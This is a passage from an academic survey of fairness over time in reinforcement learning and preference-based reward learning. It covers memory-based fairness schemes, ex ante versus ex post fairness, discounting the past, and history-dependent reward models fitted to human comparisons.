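Alamdari and colleagues write such goals as a fairness scheme with three parts. The status function $U$ takes a history and gives each person a number, such as how many items they have had so far. The filter $B$ picks the moments at which fairness matters. The extended aggregation function $W_{\text{ex}}$ turns everyone's status at those moments into a single score. If the filter picks times $t_1, \dots, t_k$, the score of a trajectory $\xi$ is

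$$\mathfrak{F}(\xi) = W_{\text{ex}}\big(U(\xi_{t_1}), \dots, U(\xi_{t_k})\big),$$

where $\xi_t$ is the history up to time $t$.

Long-term fairness uses only the status at the end. Periodic fairness uses the status after every $p$ steps, and anytime fairness uses it after every step. Bounded fairness is the general case, in which any event, such as the delivery of another million doses of vaccine, can trigger an assessment.

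Alamdari and colleagues show why timing matters by imagining a programme that delivers 80,000 doses to countries A and B over four months. One plan serves A for the first two months and B for the last two, while another splits every shipment between them. The table gives each country's running total in thousands of doses and adds a third plan, in which the countries take turns.

| Plan | Month 1 | Month 2 | Month 3 | Month 4 | Average of the smaller total |
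|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A first, then B | (20, 0) | (40, 0) | (40, 20) | (40, 40) | 15 |
| Taking turns | (20, 0) | (20, 20) | (40, 20) | (40, 40) | 20 |
| Splitting every shipment | (10, 10) | (20, 20) | (30, 30) | (40, 40) | 25 |

All three plans end at (40, 40), so long-term fairness cannot distinguish them, but a monthly assessment can. If assessments come only every two months, taking turns and splitting get the same score, 30. The time between assessments therefore determines how long an imbalance can last before it counts. As a practical example, COVAX, the international programme for sharing Covid vaccines, aimed for participating countries to progress at the same rate, and its allocation algorithm used past deliveries as an input.

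The average in the last column combines the countries at each moment and then combines the moments. Alamdari and colleagues call this order timepoint-first. A product could replace the minimum, as could one of the power means, a family of welfare functions that runs from the average to the minimum. The step across time could be a discounted sum, or a minimum, which scores the trajectory by its worst moment. If the items cannot be split, however, the worst moment is always equally bad, because somebody has nothing after the first item. A decision maker who cares about the worst moment then needs a filter that selects only the moments after each pair of items has been handed out.

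No timepoint-first score that treats A and B alike can distinguish ABAB from ABBA, because the running totals differ only after three items, when they are (2, 1) and (1, 2). Yet A is ahead twice in ABAB, while in ABBA each person is ahead once. Alamdari and colleagues suggest a score that reflects this difference. For each person, it adds up how far they are above or below the average at each moment. The score is the negative of the sum of the squares of these sums. In ABAB, A's sum is $0.5 + 0 + 0.5 + 0 = 1$ and B's is $-1$, so the score is $-2$. In ABBA both sums are zero, so the score is 0, the best possible.

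### Limits at every step and limits on average

A decision maker can also limit inequality while pursuing another goal. Balakrishnan, Bi and Soh (2022), in *SCALES*, do this with a constrained MDP, in which the agent maximises reward while keeping the expected values of other quantities below set limits. In one simulated study, a government decides at each of ten steps whether to subsidise health care for two people, which affects their health. The reward is the benefit to both people minus the government's expenses. One version keeps the gap between their benefits below 4 at every step. Another keeps only the average gap below 4, and under its policy the gap exceeded 4 at some steps.

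The average can hide much more than this, because each gap has a sign and a lead for one person cancels a later lead for the other. In the vaccine plan that serves A first, the monthly gaps are 20, 20, −20 and −20, which average zero. This plan would satisfy any limit on the average gap, even though B waits two months for its first dose. Averaging the absolute gaps gives 20, so a limit below 20 would rule out the plan. The stepwise limit should also take the absolute value of each gap before finding the largest. As printed, the formula in *SCALES* finds the largest signed gap and then takes its absolute value, which could miss a step where the second person is far ahead.

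Stepwise limits also make it hard to repair a mistake. If A receives the whole first shipment by accident, sending the whole second shipment to B makes the totals equal but breaks the limit again. When items can't be split, one person gets everything at each step, so a limit on the gap per step is either useless or impossible to meet.

Taking the minimum too early causes the same trouble. To express the principle of helping the worst-off, Balakrishnan and colleagues take the smallest reward anyone receives at each step and add up the results. In the two-round problem, someone gets nothing at each step, so AB and AA both score 0. Adding up each person's items before taking the minimum gives AB a score of 1.

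Other limits apply to probabilities. *Reinforcement Learning with Stepwise Fairness Constraints* (Deng, Sun and colleagues, 2022) requires two groups to have the same probability of a favourable decision at every step, either overall or among qualified people. Equal probabilities mean nearly equal approval rates when a bank has thousands of applicants, but they guarantee much less when there are only two people. A single coin toss between AA and BB gives A and B an equal chance of the item in each round, so it satisfies the first requirement at every step, but one of them always ends up with nothing.

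### Fair chances and fair outcomes

Ex ante fairness concerns people's expected outcomes, and ex post fairness concerns the outcomes they actually get. For a welfare function $W$, the corresponding scores are

$$\underbrace{W(\mathbb{E}[U])}_{\text{ex ante}} \qquad \text{and} \qquad \underbrace{\mathbb{E}[W(U)]}_{\text{ex post}}.$$

Researchers in multi-objective reinforcement learning call them the scalarised expected return and the expected scalarised return. Alamdari and colleagues use the ex post form, since they score each trajectory and then average over trajectories. With the minimum as the welfare function, the two-round problem gives:

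| Plan | Expected items for A and B | Ex ante score | Ex post score |
|---|---|---|---|
| AA | 2 and 0 | 0 | 0 |
| One toss between AA and BB | 1 and 1 | 1 | 0 |
| A separate toss for each item | 1 and 1 | 1 | 0.5 |
| AB | 1 and 1 | 1 | 1 |

AB is best on both scores in this table, but sometimes the scores favour different plans. *AETDICE* (Kim, Suh and colleagues, 2026) gives an example that uses the product of two people's returns. Two of the three actions lead to a product of 9, and the third leads to a product of 16. The returns could be, for example, 9 and 1, 1 and 9, and 4 and 4. Choosing between the first two actions with equal probability gives expected returns with a product of 25, although the product people experience is still 9. The ex ante score therefore favours the mixture, and the ex post score favours the third action. No weighted sum of the returns would choose the third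 action.

Many people would probably rank AB above the single toss, and the single toss above AA. Neither score gives this ranking, because the ex ante score ties the toss with AB and the ex post score ties it with AA. Kim and colleagues allow objectives that apply one non-linear function to each trajectory's returns and another to the resulting expectations. The average of the two scores in the table is one such objective. It gives 0, 0.5, 0.75 and 1, which matches the ranking these people would choose.

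The choice also depends on how often the policy will run. According to *Navigating the Social Welfare Frontier* (2025), the ex post score suits a policy that runs once, and the ex ante score suits one that runs many times while the gains accumulate. If someone tosses the coin between AA and BB every week for a year, A can expect 52 of the 104 items, give or take about 7, so both people end up with a reasonable share. But if the items are doses of a drug that both need this week, the long-run average doesn't help the person who loses the toss.

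Ex ante fairness is much easier to achieve. If everyone has an equal chance of getting each item, nobody expects to prefer another person's share. As *Randomized Online Fair Division* (2026) points out, the draws don't even have to be independent, so one draw could decide who gets everything. Randomness does not help if the division must be fair ex post, meaning in every outcome that could occur. If a randomised rule guarantees this for any sequence of items fixed in advance, a deterministic rule can give the same guarantee by always making some choice that the randomised rule might have made. In *Fair Dynamic Rationing* (2021), the best possible ex post guarantee depends on how many people are sharing, but the best ex ante guarantee does not.

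### Diamond's objection and the mother's coin

In 1967, Peter Diamond objected to Harsanyi with an example in which only one of two people, A and B, can receive a benefit. If society doesn't mind which of them gets it, independence implies that a fair coin toss is no better than giving it to A for certain. Diamond preferred the toss because it gives B a chance, and he concluded that independence is the wrong requirement for a society's preferences.

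In 1989 the economist Mark Machina described a mother who has one treat and two children, Abigail and Benjamin. She is indifferent about which child gets the treat, but she prefers tossing a coin to simply giving it to either one. Before the toss, Benjamin gets her to sign a statement of this preference. He loses the toss, and as she is about to hand the treat to Abigail, he shows her the statement and asks her to toss again.

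Benjamin can point out that neither child has the treat yet. If the mother prefers tossing a coin to giving the treat to Abigail, she should apparently toss again, and keep tossing for as long as he loses. Machina expected her to answer that Benjamin had already had his chance, and thought she would be right. On his view, a risk that someone has already run can still matter after the result is known. Benjamin assumes that it can't, but people who reject independence have no reason to agree.

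Defenders of independence, such as the philosopher John Broome, reply that the story describes the outcomes in too little detail. They count "Abigail gets the treat after a fair toss" and "Abigail gets the treat because her mother picked her" as different outcomes. If the mother values them at, say, 1 and 0.8, she will toss the coin once and accept the result, and her preferences will satisfy independence.

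The weakness of this reply is that it can defend any preference. If every detail of how an outcome came about can be part of the outcome, no pattern of choices violates independence, so the axiom rules nothing out. Broome responds by distinguishing two outcomes only if it is rational to care about the difference. That requires judging which differences matter, and the axioms were supposed to make such judgements unnecessary. The axioms also require the mother to rank lotteries over all outcomes, including one that yields "Abigail wins a fair toss" for certain, which is awkward because a fair toss could have gone the other way.

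For preference inference, redescription is a proposal to record more than who received what, since Abigail gets the treat in both cases. The record also has to include the toss, and perhaps the odds. Someone could check whether the odds matter by asking the mother to compare a fair coin with one that favours Abigail 60 to 40. If she prefers the fair coin, recording only that a toss took place leaves out something she cares about.

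### What a fair policy has to remember

Ex ante goals don't require a memory of past allocations. Siddique, Weng and Zimmer (2020), in *Learning Fair Policies in Multiobjective (Deep) Reinforcement Learning*, prove that if a goal depends only on expected discounted returns, some stationary randomised policy is optimal. A stationary policy uses the same action probabilities whenever it reaches a given state. The proof uses the fact that for any policy, there is a stationary randomised one with the same occupancy measure, and so with the same expected returns.

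The substitution is safe only for ex ante goals. In the two-round problem, tossing a coin separately for each item gives the same occupancy measure as tossing once to choose between AA and BB, but the separate tosses have a higher ex post score in the table.

The best policy can also depend on where one starts. Siddique and colleagues give a three-state example in which a policy that is optimal from one state is no longer optimal from the next. The plan AB has the same problem. Over both rounds, it gives each person one item. But if someone forgets round one and asks how to share the remaining item, the plan gives everything to B, and a coin toss looks fairer. Economists call this dynamic inconsistency. Because of it, the agent has to keep following its original plan, as the mother does, and the usual method of solving the last step first and working backwards can fail.

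Ex post goals require memory in general. Kim and colleagues add the accumulated returns and the time to the state and, like Bowling and colleagues, use the change in the score so far as the reward. The enlarged problem is an ordinary reinforcement learning problem, but it may still be hard to solve. In *Welfare and Fairness in Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning*, Fan, Tian and Peng (2022) prove that maximising the expected product of returns is computationally intractable, even approximately and with a finite set of states.

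How much memory is enough? Alamdari and colleagues add a finite set $M$ of memory states, a starting memory state and an update rule $\mu$. After each step, the rule computes

$$m_{t+1} = \mu(m_t, a_t, s_{t+1})$$

from the old memory state, the action and the new state. The aim is that anyone who looks at the current state and memory can work out everyone's status.

Such a memory exists exactly when the status function is value-regular, meaning that it takes finitely many values and, for each value, a finite automaton can recognise the histories that lead to it. A finite automaton reads a sequence one symbol at a time and has a fixed number of internal states. It can keep track of who received the last item, or whether B has ever missed three in a row, but not of exact totals in a process that never ends.

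Alamdari and colleagues prove that the condition is sufficient (Theorem 5.4) by building one automaton for each possible value and running them side by side. At any moment exactly one accepts the history, and it identifies the current value. They prove the converse (Theorem 5.5) by observing that if a finite memory works, the state and memory together already form the required automata.

An agent may need to know more than everyone's current status to choose an action. If the score depends on the worst moment so far, the agent must remember how bad that moment was. A periodic scheme also needs a counter that shows when the next assessment is due.

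### Learning with imagined histories

Real processes usually end, so the number of possible tallies of past items is normally finite, but it can still be very large. If five people share up to 100 items, there are more than 96 million possible tallies, and a learning agent that had to experience each one separately would learn very slowly.

Alamdari and colleagues' algorithm FairQCM reduces this burden by reusing each experience with other tallies. It builds on Q-learning, which keeps an estimate of the return from taking each action in each state and adjusts the estimate after every step. It applies to schemes in which the score is a discounted sum of the welfare at each moment, so that this welfare can serve as the reward. Each step of learning goes as follows:

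1. The agent is in state $s_t$ with memory $m_t$. It picks some other memory states $m'_t$ that it might have had.
2. It takes an action and observes the next state, the new memory state and the reward.
3. For each alternative $m'_t$, it applies the update rule to the same action and next state, and computes the reward that would have followed.
4. It updates its estimates with the real experience and all the imagined ones.

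Suppose A has 3 items and B has 1, welfare is the sum of $\log(1 + \text{items})$, and the agent gives the next item to B. The tally becomes (3, 2) and the reward is $\log 4 + \log 3 \approx 2.48$. The agent can also learn from the same action by imagining that the tally started at (4, 2). Giving B the item would then have led to (4, 3) and a reward of $\log 5 + \log 4 \approx 3.00$.

This works because the memory only records events and has no effect on which state comes next. The agent must also choose the alternatives before it sees the result of its action. If it imagined extra experiences only after somebody won a lottery, it would overestimate the chance of winning. Alamdari and colleagues prove that the estimates converge to the correct values under the usual conditions for Q-learning, which include trying every action in every state infinitely often. They adapted the idea from a method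 for reward machines, which are automata that give rewards based on past events.

In the main experiment, a shop bakes one doughnut at each of 100 steps. Each of five customers is at the counter with probability 0.8, and a doughnut for an absent customer goes to waste. The reward is the logarithmic sum above, or zero if the doughnut is wasted. FairQCM accumulated more welfare than agents that kept a full tally, stored only each customer's lead over the worst-off, or reset the tally whenever all customers had received the same number. An agent with a recurrent network, which had to learn its own summary of the past, did better than some of the agents with hand-made tallies and learned sooner not to waste doughnuts.

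The comparison isn't fully controlled, because FairQCM trained on batches of 2,048 experiences and the agents with hand-made tallies trained on batches of 64. FairQCM also did best in a smaller test with only three customers and twelve steps, which used no neural networks or batches. That test is better evidence that the imagined tallies themselves help.

The lending experiment has four applicants in two groups. Applicants in group A start with a 50 per cent chance of repaying a loan, and those in group B with a 90 per cent chance. At each of 40 steps the bank grants one loan. Repayment raises the applicant's credit score and default lowers it. The fairness score is minus the absolute difference between the numbers of loans granted to the two groups, and the bank incurs a large penalty if it misses a 10 per cent profit margin. Every method met the margin, and FairQCM achieved the best fairness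 score. But the status function counts loans granted, so a loan to group A that ends in default counts as much as one that is repaid, and a better algorithm would not correct this.

### Forgetting on purpose

FairQCM uses each experience more efficiently but leaves the tally as large as before. Kumar and Yeoh (2025), in *Past-Discounting is Key for Learning Markovian Fairness with Long Horizons*, propose to let old allocations fade. If person $i$ gains $u_i^t$ at step $t$, the memory becomes

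$$Z_i^t = \gamma_p Z_i^{t-1} + u_i^t,$$

where $\gamma_p$ is a discount on the past. At $\gamma_p = 1$ the agent remembers everything, and at $\gamma_p = 0$ it considers only the present step. For anything in between, the memory never exceeds $u_{\max}/(1-\gamma_p)$, where $u_{\max}$ is the most that anyone can gain in one step. With $\gamma_p = 0.9$ and one item per step, this limit is 10, however long the process lasts. An allocation loses half its weight after about 7 steps, compared with about 69 steps at $\gamma_p = 0.99$.

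The proposal changes the goal as well as the size of the memory. Kumar and Yeoh imagine that Alice is alone for ten steps before Bob joins. If she received one item at each step, a decision maker who remembers everything and favours the worse-off person gives Bob the next ten. With $\gamma_p = 0.9$, Alice's ten items count as only about 6.5 when Bob arrives, and Bob overtakes her after receiving five items. The number of items Bob receives before Alice's next turn is therefore evidence of how quickly the decision maker forgets.

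Fading can also represent a concern with taking turns, which an ordinary tally leaves out. The discounted memory is (0.9, 1) after AB and (1, 0.9) after BA. A decision maker who helps the person with less therefore gives the next item to A after AB and to B after BA.

Kumar and Yeoh support their rule with psychological research suggesting that people give less weight to distant events. But that research doesn't show that people are right to do so. Kumar and Yeoh also say that historical disparities are crucial in long-term health care and education funding, where a group may have a claim precisely because it was neglected for years.

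In their experiments, a learning agent distributes two resources among ten recipients at each step. Two of the recipients nearly always gain more from a resource than the others. The agent with a complete memory learned fair policies in episodes of up to 500 steps. In episodes of 10,000 steps, it did no better than an agent with no memory, while the agents that discounted the past still learned. However, every agent trained for a million steps, which allows only 100 episodes of that length. The complete memory also fed ever larger totals into the network. Storing only the differences between recipients, which stay small under a fair policy, might have helped, so the results do not establish that discounting the past is the only remedy.

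### People who discount the future differently

A decision maker may need memory even if it has no special concern for equality. *Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards* (Pitis, 2023) adds up the values of several objectives that have different discount factors. Its example is a person who can work or play each day, where play is worth 0.5 with a discount factor of 0.5 and work is worth 0.3 with a discount factor of 0.9.

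| Plan | Total value today |
|---|---|
| Play forever | 1.00 |
| Work forever | 3.00 |
| Play once, then work forever | 3.20 |
| Play twice, then work forever | 3.18 |

The best plan is to play today and work from tomorrow. But tomorrow the person faces the same choice with the same numbers and decides to play once more. So they play every day, which is the worst plan in the table.

Pitis proves that no choice of fixed weights avoids this problem in general. The proof assumes that each individual's preferences satisfy the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms and are dynamically consistent, meaning that individuals rank tomorrow's options today as they will rank them tomorrow. A rule that combines these preferences without using history cannot meet all four of these requirements: the group's preferences satisfy the same conditions, the group is indifferent whenever every individual is (as in Harsanyi's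 theorem), every individual has some influence, and the rule works for any combination of individual preferences.

The argument combines discounting with Harsanyi's weighted sum, in which the weights $w_i$ are the same today and tomorrow. Putting one step in front of every option multiplies differences in individual $i$'s value by $\gamma_i$ and differences in the group's value by $\gamma$. Comparing the two sides gives

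$$w_i\,\gamma_i = w_i\,\gamma \quad \text{for every } i.$$

No weight is zero, so everyone must have the same discount factor as the group. People with different discount factors break the equation.

The planner can solve the problem by multiplying each person's weight by that person's discount factor after each step. Suppose A and B have discount factors of 0.5 and 0.9 and both start with a weight of 1. After three steps, their weights are $0.5^3 = 0.125$ and $0.9^3 = 0.729$, a ratio of about 1 to 5.8. A consistent planner must therefore know how much time has passed. In the two-round problem, the round number provides this, but in an endless process the state often doesn't include the time. If the discount factors depend on the actions, the planner must keep a running product of each person's discount factors, which still takes far less storage than the whole history.

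Consistency has an unattractive consequence for A. After 20 steps the ratio is about 1 to 127,000, so the planner practically ignores A, who is still there and still wants things. Pitis observes that dynamic consistency in effect lets the first planner decide for everyone who comes later. As a compromise he proposes historical discounting, which moves the weights part of the way back to their starting values after every step:

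$$y_i \leftarrow \eta\, y_i\, \frac{\gamma_i}{\gamma} + (1-\eta)\, w_i.$$

Here $y_i$ is the current weight, and $\eta$ is between 0 and 1. At $\eta = 1$ the first planner's wishes bind forever, and at $\eta = 0$ every step starts afresh. If people's preferences change, their new weights replace $w_i$.

Pitis tries this on a version of the example in which the person gradually comes to value playing once every ten days. At $\eta = 1$ they play once and then work forever, which is worth 3.200 to the first planner, but they never act on the new preference. At $\eta = 0$ they play for five days before settling into the new routine, which is worth 2.635 to the first planner. At $\eta = 0.9$ they play once, work for 14 days and then play every ten days, which is worth 3.105, so the first planner gives up about 3 per cent to make later preferences count.

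The other drawback is that plans are no longer fully consistent, since later planners will depart from what the first one intended. Somebody also has to choose $\eta$ without guidance from the axioms, which don't determine the group's own discount factor $\gamma$ either. Pitis calls the choice of $\gamma$ a normative question and warns against accepting an answer just because it seems to work.

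## Collecting comparisons of whole sequences and fitting a history-dependent reward

A fairness goal has details that only the decision maker can supply, such as how quickly past allocations should lose weight. A learning agent can infer these details by showing people pairs of sequences and fitting a model to their choices. The choice of pairs matters because interpreting each kind requires a different assumption about what people have in mind when they compare the sequences.

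Comparing complete trajectories requires the fewest assumptions, since the judge sees everything that happened and nothing comes afterwards. But complete trajectories take a long time to watch, and one answer about a hundred steps gives little information about any particular step. Christiano and colleagues used short clips because they take less time to watch, but a clip omits what happened before and after it. If a clip shows B receiving an item, a judge who wants equal shares needs to know what B already had. A model fitted only to clips cannot learn how much anything before the start of a clip matters.

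Pairs that differ only in order, such as AB and BA, keep the totals equal, so they isolate the judge's attitude to timing. One such pair cannot show that the objective is non-additive, because rewards that vary by round can fit either answer. Showing this requires asking the judge about the same change against two different backgrounds, as in the earlier two-question test. If each judge's objective is additive, each should answer the same way both times, so the proportion favouring the change should stay the same even if the judges disagree with each other.

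### How people judge sequences

Loewenstein and Prelec (1993), in *Preferences for Sequences of Outcomes*, ran a test of this kind with restaurant dinners. They asked 51 visitors to a Chicago museum to plan five Saturday nights. When the plans had one French dinner and four evenings at home, 88 per cent preferred the French dinner on the third weekend and 12 per cent on the first. When the researchers added a lobster dinner on the fifth weekend of both plans, 51 per cent preferred the French dinner on the first. If people valued a plan as the sum of its evenings, the lobster dinner would add the same amount to both plans and these proportions should not change. Instead, at least 39 per cent of the visitors switched.

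Loewenstein and Prelec explain such choices by a liking for improvement and a liking for spreading good things out. If $u_t$ is the utility of period $t$ and there are $n$ periods, their model is

$$d_t = \frac{t}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} u_i - \sum_{i=1}^{t} u_i, \qquad \text{value} = \sum_t u_t + \beta \sum_t d_t + \sigma \sum_t |d_t|.$$

Here $d_t$ measures how far the running total lags behind an even spread. A positive $\beta$ means the person likes improvement, and a negative $\sigma$ means they like good things spread evenly.

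Only the liking for spread conflicts with an additive objective. The term $\sum_t d_t$ is a weighted sum of the utilities, so someone with $\sigma = 0$ just weights later periods differently. A preference for happy endings is therefore not evidence against an additive objective, as long as the model allows later rewards to count for more.

In one study, 52 visitors rated all 30 orderings of one very enjoyable weekend, two moderately enjoyable ones and two boring ones. The estimates of $\beta$ were positive for 77 per cent of them, and the estimates of $\sigma$ were negative for 67 per cent. With the value of a moderate weekend fixed halfway between the other two, the average correlation between the model's predictions and the actual ratings was 0.52. The correlation was 0.38 for a discounted sum, and 0.08 for one that had to favour earlier periods. The model would have fitted somewhat better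 anyway because it has an extra parameter. It also doesn't fully explain the dinners. To switch as the visitors did, someone must like spread more than improvement, but the average estimates were $\beta = 0.28$ for improvement and $\sigma = -0.13$ for spread.

The second study directly tested whether a sequence's value is the sum of its weekends' values. Another 57 visitors rated sets of sequences in which one weekend was either boring or very enjoyable and the other four stayed the same. If the values add up, changing that one weekend should not affect how the sequences in a set rank against each other. Of 36 sequences, 14 changed rank significantly, 13 of them in the direction the model predicted.

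Mentioning the rest of a sequence in the question can also change people's answers. Loewenstein and Prelec asked students who preferred a French restaurant to a Greek one when they wanted the French dinner, and 80 per cent chose one month from now over two. When the question included a Greek dinner on the other date, 57 per cent wanted the French dinner second. The same thing happened when the question replaced the Greek dinner with dinner at home, even though most people would have eaten at home anyway.

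Kahneman, Fredrickson and colleagues had people experience both sequences before choosing between them (*When More Pain Is Preferred to Less*, 1993). In the short trial, 32 students held one hand in water at 14°C for 60 seconds. In the long trial, they did the same with the other hand, then kept it there for another 30 seconds while the water warmed to about 15°C, which most of them still found painful. When asked which trial they would repeat, 22 of the 32 chose the long one. In a replication where nobody had to report discomfort during the trials, 24 of 37 people also chose the long one.

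If every painful second counts against a trial, no sum can favour the long one, but an average of the worst and last moments can. On a scale from 0 to 14, mean discomfort was about 8.4 after 60 seconds in both trials, then fell by 2.65 points in the long trial's extra 30 seconds. Taking 8.4 as the worst moment, the average is 8.4 for the short trial and about 7 for the long one. Of the 21 students whose discomfort fell by at least two points, 17 chose the long trial, while the other 11 students split almost evenly.

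### Answers that people might take back

Kahneman and colleagues call this choice a mistake. They don't believe anyone would keep a hand in the warming water if offered a dry towel after 60 seconds. One participant compared the durations afterwards and muttered, "The choice I made doesn't seem to make much sense."

An additive model could fit the students' choices by giving the last 30 seconds a positive reward, but an agent acting on this reward would prolong the pain. A model based on the worst and last moments describes the choices better, but an agent acting on it would also add a milder ending to every unpleasant experience. Kahneman and colleagues see the same difficulty in medicine. Few patients would agree in advance to extra pain for a better memory, yet patients who have experienced both versions of a procedure would probably choose to repeat the longer one. The researchers leave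 open which preference should count.

The dinners and weekends were hypothetical and involved no losses, and Loewenstein and Prelec did not check whether people would stick to a plan that made them wait. Neither study asked anyone to share things between other people. The evidence therefore shows that sums describe people's answers badly, but not that people would defend those answers after thinking about them. An interviewer could find out by showing judges their conflicting answers, along with the totals, and asking again. People would probably stand by wanting both A and B to get something, but not by choosing the long trial.

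### One memory feature

Suppose 90 per cent of judges prefer AB to AA, and 90 per cent prefer BA to BB. As before, an additive Bradley–Terry model must give these two answers probabilities of $p$ and $1-p$. Its log loss, the average of minus the logarithm of the probability it gave to each actual answer, is

$$-\tfrac{1}{2}\left[0.9\ln p + 0.1\ln(1-p)\right] - \tfrac{1}{2}\left[0.9\ln(1-p) + 0.1\ln p\right] = -\tfrac{1}{2}\left[\ln p + \ln(1-p)\right].$$

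The loss is lowest at $p = 0.5$, where it is $\ln 2 \approx 0.693$. The best additive model therefore predicts 50 per cent for both questions, even though nine out of ten judges agree on each one. It would make the same predictions if the judges answered at random.

Now add a memory state that records who got the first item, and a feature that equals 1 if the second item goes to the other person. If this feature has weight $w$, the model predicts $1/(1+e^{-w})$ for both answers. Setting $w = \ln 9 \approx 2.2$ gives 90 per cent for each, and the loss falls to

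$$-0.9\ln 0.9 - 0.1\ln 0.1 \approx 0.325.$$

No model that sees only the questions can do better, because the remaining loss comes from disagreement among the answers to each question. The difference is clear even in small samples. If 18 of 20 answers go the expected way, the full set of 20 is nearly 1,600 times more probable under the model with memory than under the one without.

Mixing judges with different additive preferences cannot produce this pattern, because each judge's probabilities for the two answers add up to 100 per cent. The averages must too, but 90 and 90 add up to 180. Mixing can, however, hide a dependence on history. If half the judges want equal shares and the other half want one person to get both items, the pooled answers may be 50 per cent for both questions. *PrefMoE* (2026) criticises existing methods because they fit a single reward model to labels from crowd workers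 or synthetic judges, as if all the labels came from one consistent source. It uses a mixture of expert models instead.

The two questions also cannot distinguish turn-taking from a tally, because both features favour the same person in round two. The earlier comparison of ABA with ABB can distinguish them, because with the same weight, a turn-taking feature predicts that 90 per cent will prefer ABA, while a tally predicts 50 per cent.

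### Learning what to remember

In the example somebody had to guess the feature. Early, Bewley and colleagues (2022), in *Non-Markovian Reward Modelling from Trajectory Labels via Interpretable Multiple Instance Learning*, train a network to find it. In multiple-instance learning, each label describes a whole bag of items, and the method must work out what each item contributed. Here a trajectory is the bag, its steps are the items and its return is the label:

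$$G(\xi) = \sum_t R(s_t, a_t, h_{t+1}), \qquad h_{t+1} = \delta(h_t, s_t, a_t).$$

The hidden state $h$ plays the same role as the memory state in a fairness scheme, but the method has to learn the update rule $\delta$ as well as the reward $R$. Early and colleagues use an LSTM, a recurrent network with gates that control what it keeps and discards.

They compare three designs. The first reads the trajectory, predicts the return from the final memory, and takes each step's reward to be the change in the predicted return. The second outputs a reward at every step and trains on the sum of these rewards. The third does the same, but also passes the current state and action directly to the part of the network that computes the reward, so the memory only has to store the past.

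In one task, an agent must collect a key before a treasure zone is worth anything, but the state contains only the agent's position. These are the mean squared errors:

| Model | Error in return | Error in step rewards |
|---|---|---|
| No memory | 7.76 | 0.011 |
| Return from final memory | 0.36 | 0.010 |
| Reward at each step | 0.49 | 0.002 |
| Reward at each step, with direct input | 0.39 | 0.001 |

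The design that best predicts the returns of whole trajectories produces step rewards that are barely more accurate than those of the model without memory. An agent trains on the step rewards, so accurate return predictions don't guarantee a usable reward.

The other tasks involve a treasure that does harm for the first 50 steps, a treasure zone that moves, a charging zone that determines how much the treasure is worth, and a lunar lander that must take off again after 50 steps on its pad. Agents trained with the direct-input design did best overall. They received the model's memory as well as its reward, because without the memory they could not have known whether they had the key. In the timed-treasure and lander tasks, they outperformed agents that had the true reward and hidden state. Early and colleagues think the learned reward and memory were easier to learn from.

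Early and colleagues computed the returns from known rewards instead of having people label the data. They limited the memory to two numbers because they knew two were enough. They tested random errors by swapping labels between trajectories. On almost every measure, they had to swap at least 30 per cent of the labels before the direct-input design did as badly as the memoryless model did with perfect labels. But people's errors may be systematic, as in the cold-water trials, and a flexible memory could learn those errors too.

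### Preference Transformer

Kim, Park and colleagues (2023), in *Preference Transformer*, work with comparisons by people. A transformer is a network that uses a mechanism called attention to decide how much each part of a sequence matters to the others. Their model scores a clip by

$$\sum_t w_t\, \hat r_t, \qquad \hat r_t = \hat r(\text{steps } 1 \text{ to } t), \quad w_t = w(\text{whole clip})_t,$$

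and uses this score in the Bradley–Terry formula. The first part of the network looks only backwards, so each reward depends on the clip up to that step. A final attention layer then looks at the whole clip and decides how much weight each reward deserves. The weights add up to one, so the score is an average rather than a total.

The researchers judged the clips themselves, comparing 100 to 1,000 pairs for each dataset. A standard algorithm then learned policies from recorded behaviour and the fitted rewards. The table gives average scores for the maze, walking and hopping tasks, and average success rates for a robot arm.

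| Reward used in training | Mazes | Walking and hopping | Robot arm |
|---|---|---|---|
| The benchmark's own reward | 58.8 | 84.4 | 78.6 |
| Markov reward | 20.2 | 62.4 | 72.8 |
| LSTM reward | 24.3 | 71.0 | 68.7 |
| Preference Transformer | 49.4 | 83.7 | 74.7 |

Preference Transformer also taught a simulated hopping robot to do a double backflip, using 300 comparisons. An agent trained with a Markov reward failed to learn it, which makes sense because the robot's current position doesn't show how many times it has turned over.

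The maze results are weaker evidence that people's judgements depend on history. Preference Transformer also performed well with scripted judges that added up the benchmark's Markov reward. Kim and colleagues suggest that the history helps it produce a reward that is easier to learn from, which could also explain part of its success with human judges. They also found that the scripted judges often disagreed with the human ones, for example because the scripts did not account for which way the robot was heading, so tests with scripted judges may be misleading.

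The agent can also rank clips differently from the reward model, because the agent receives the rewards $\hat r_t$ without the weights. Suppose one clip has rewards of 8 and 0 with weights of 0.2 and 0.8, and another has rewards of 3 and 3. The model scores them at 1.6 and 3, so it predicts that judges will usually prefer the second. An agent that adds up the rewards prefers the first, by 8 to 6. In the main experiments, the policy also saw only the current state. In the two-round problem, such a policy could not take into account who had received the first item, even if the reward model did.

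### Is it really the history that helps?

A Markov model can do much better than the table suggests. Hejna and Sadigh (2023), in *Inverse Preference Learning*, drop the separate reward network. For a fixed policy, the value functions determine the reward,

$$r(s,a) = Q(s,a) - \gamma\, \mathbb{E}[V(s')],$$

where $Q$ is the expected return after taking an action in a state, $V$ is the expected return from a state, and $s'$ is the next state. They therefore fit $Q$ directly to the comparisons. Their method was competitive with transformers and other history-dependent rewards on a range of control and robotics benchmarks, with fewer learned parameters.

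Small details can also affect the Markov baseline. *Hindsight Preference Learning for Offline Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (2024) reports that the baseline's performance collapsed in some simulated robot tasks without a final layer that kept rewards between 0 and 1. Adding a constant to every reward doesn't change comparisons of equally long clips, but if an episode ends when the robot falls over, that constant can determine whether falling gives a higher total reward than staying upright. On one hopping dataset, Kim and colleagues' Markov reward led to a score of 11.6 and Preference Transformer to 84.5. A detail of this kind may account for some of that gap.

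More recent work has mostly refined the history-dependent models. *Reward Models in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes a variant by Verma and Metcalf that takes its weights from a transformer trained to predict the environment's transitions. *PrefMoE* builds on PrefMMT, which models how states and actions each develop over time and how they interact. This work does not refute the idea that people's judgements depend on history, but scores on these benchmarks cannot establish it. The dinner experiment is better evidence because it varies only the background.

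### Judging a clip by where it leads

People may also judge a clip by something other than the rewards in it. Suppose a robot in a maze pays a cost of 1 per step, and two clips each show two steps. Both have a return of −2, but most people would prefer the clip in which the robot heads for the exit. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, propose that people judge clips by regret, the amount by which each decision falls short of the best one available. The negative of regret is the cumulative advantage,

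$$\sum_t \left[Q^*(s_t, a_t) - V^*(s_t)\right],$$

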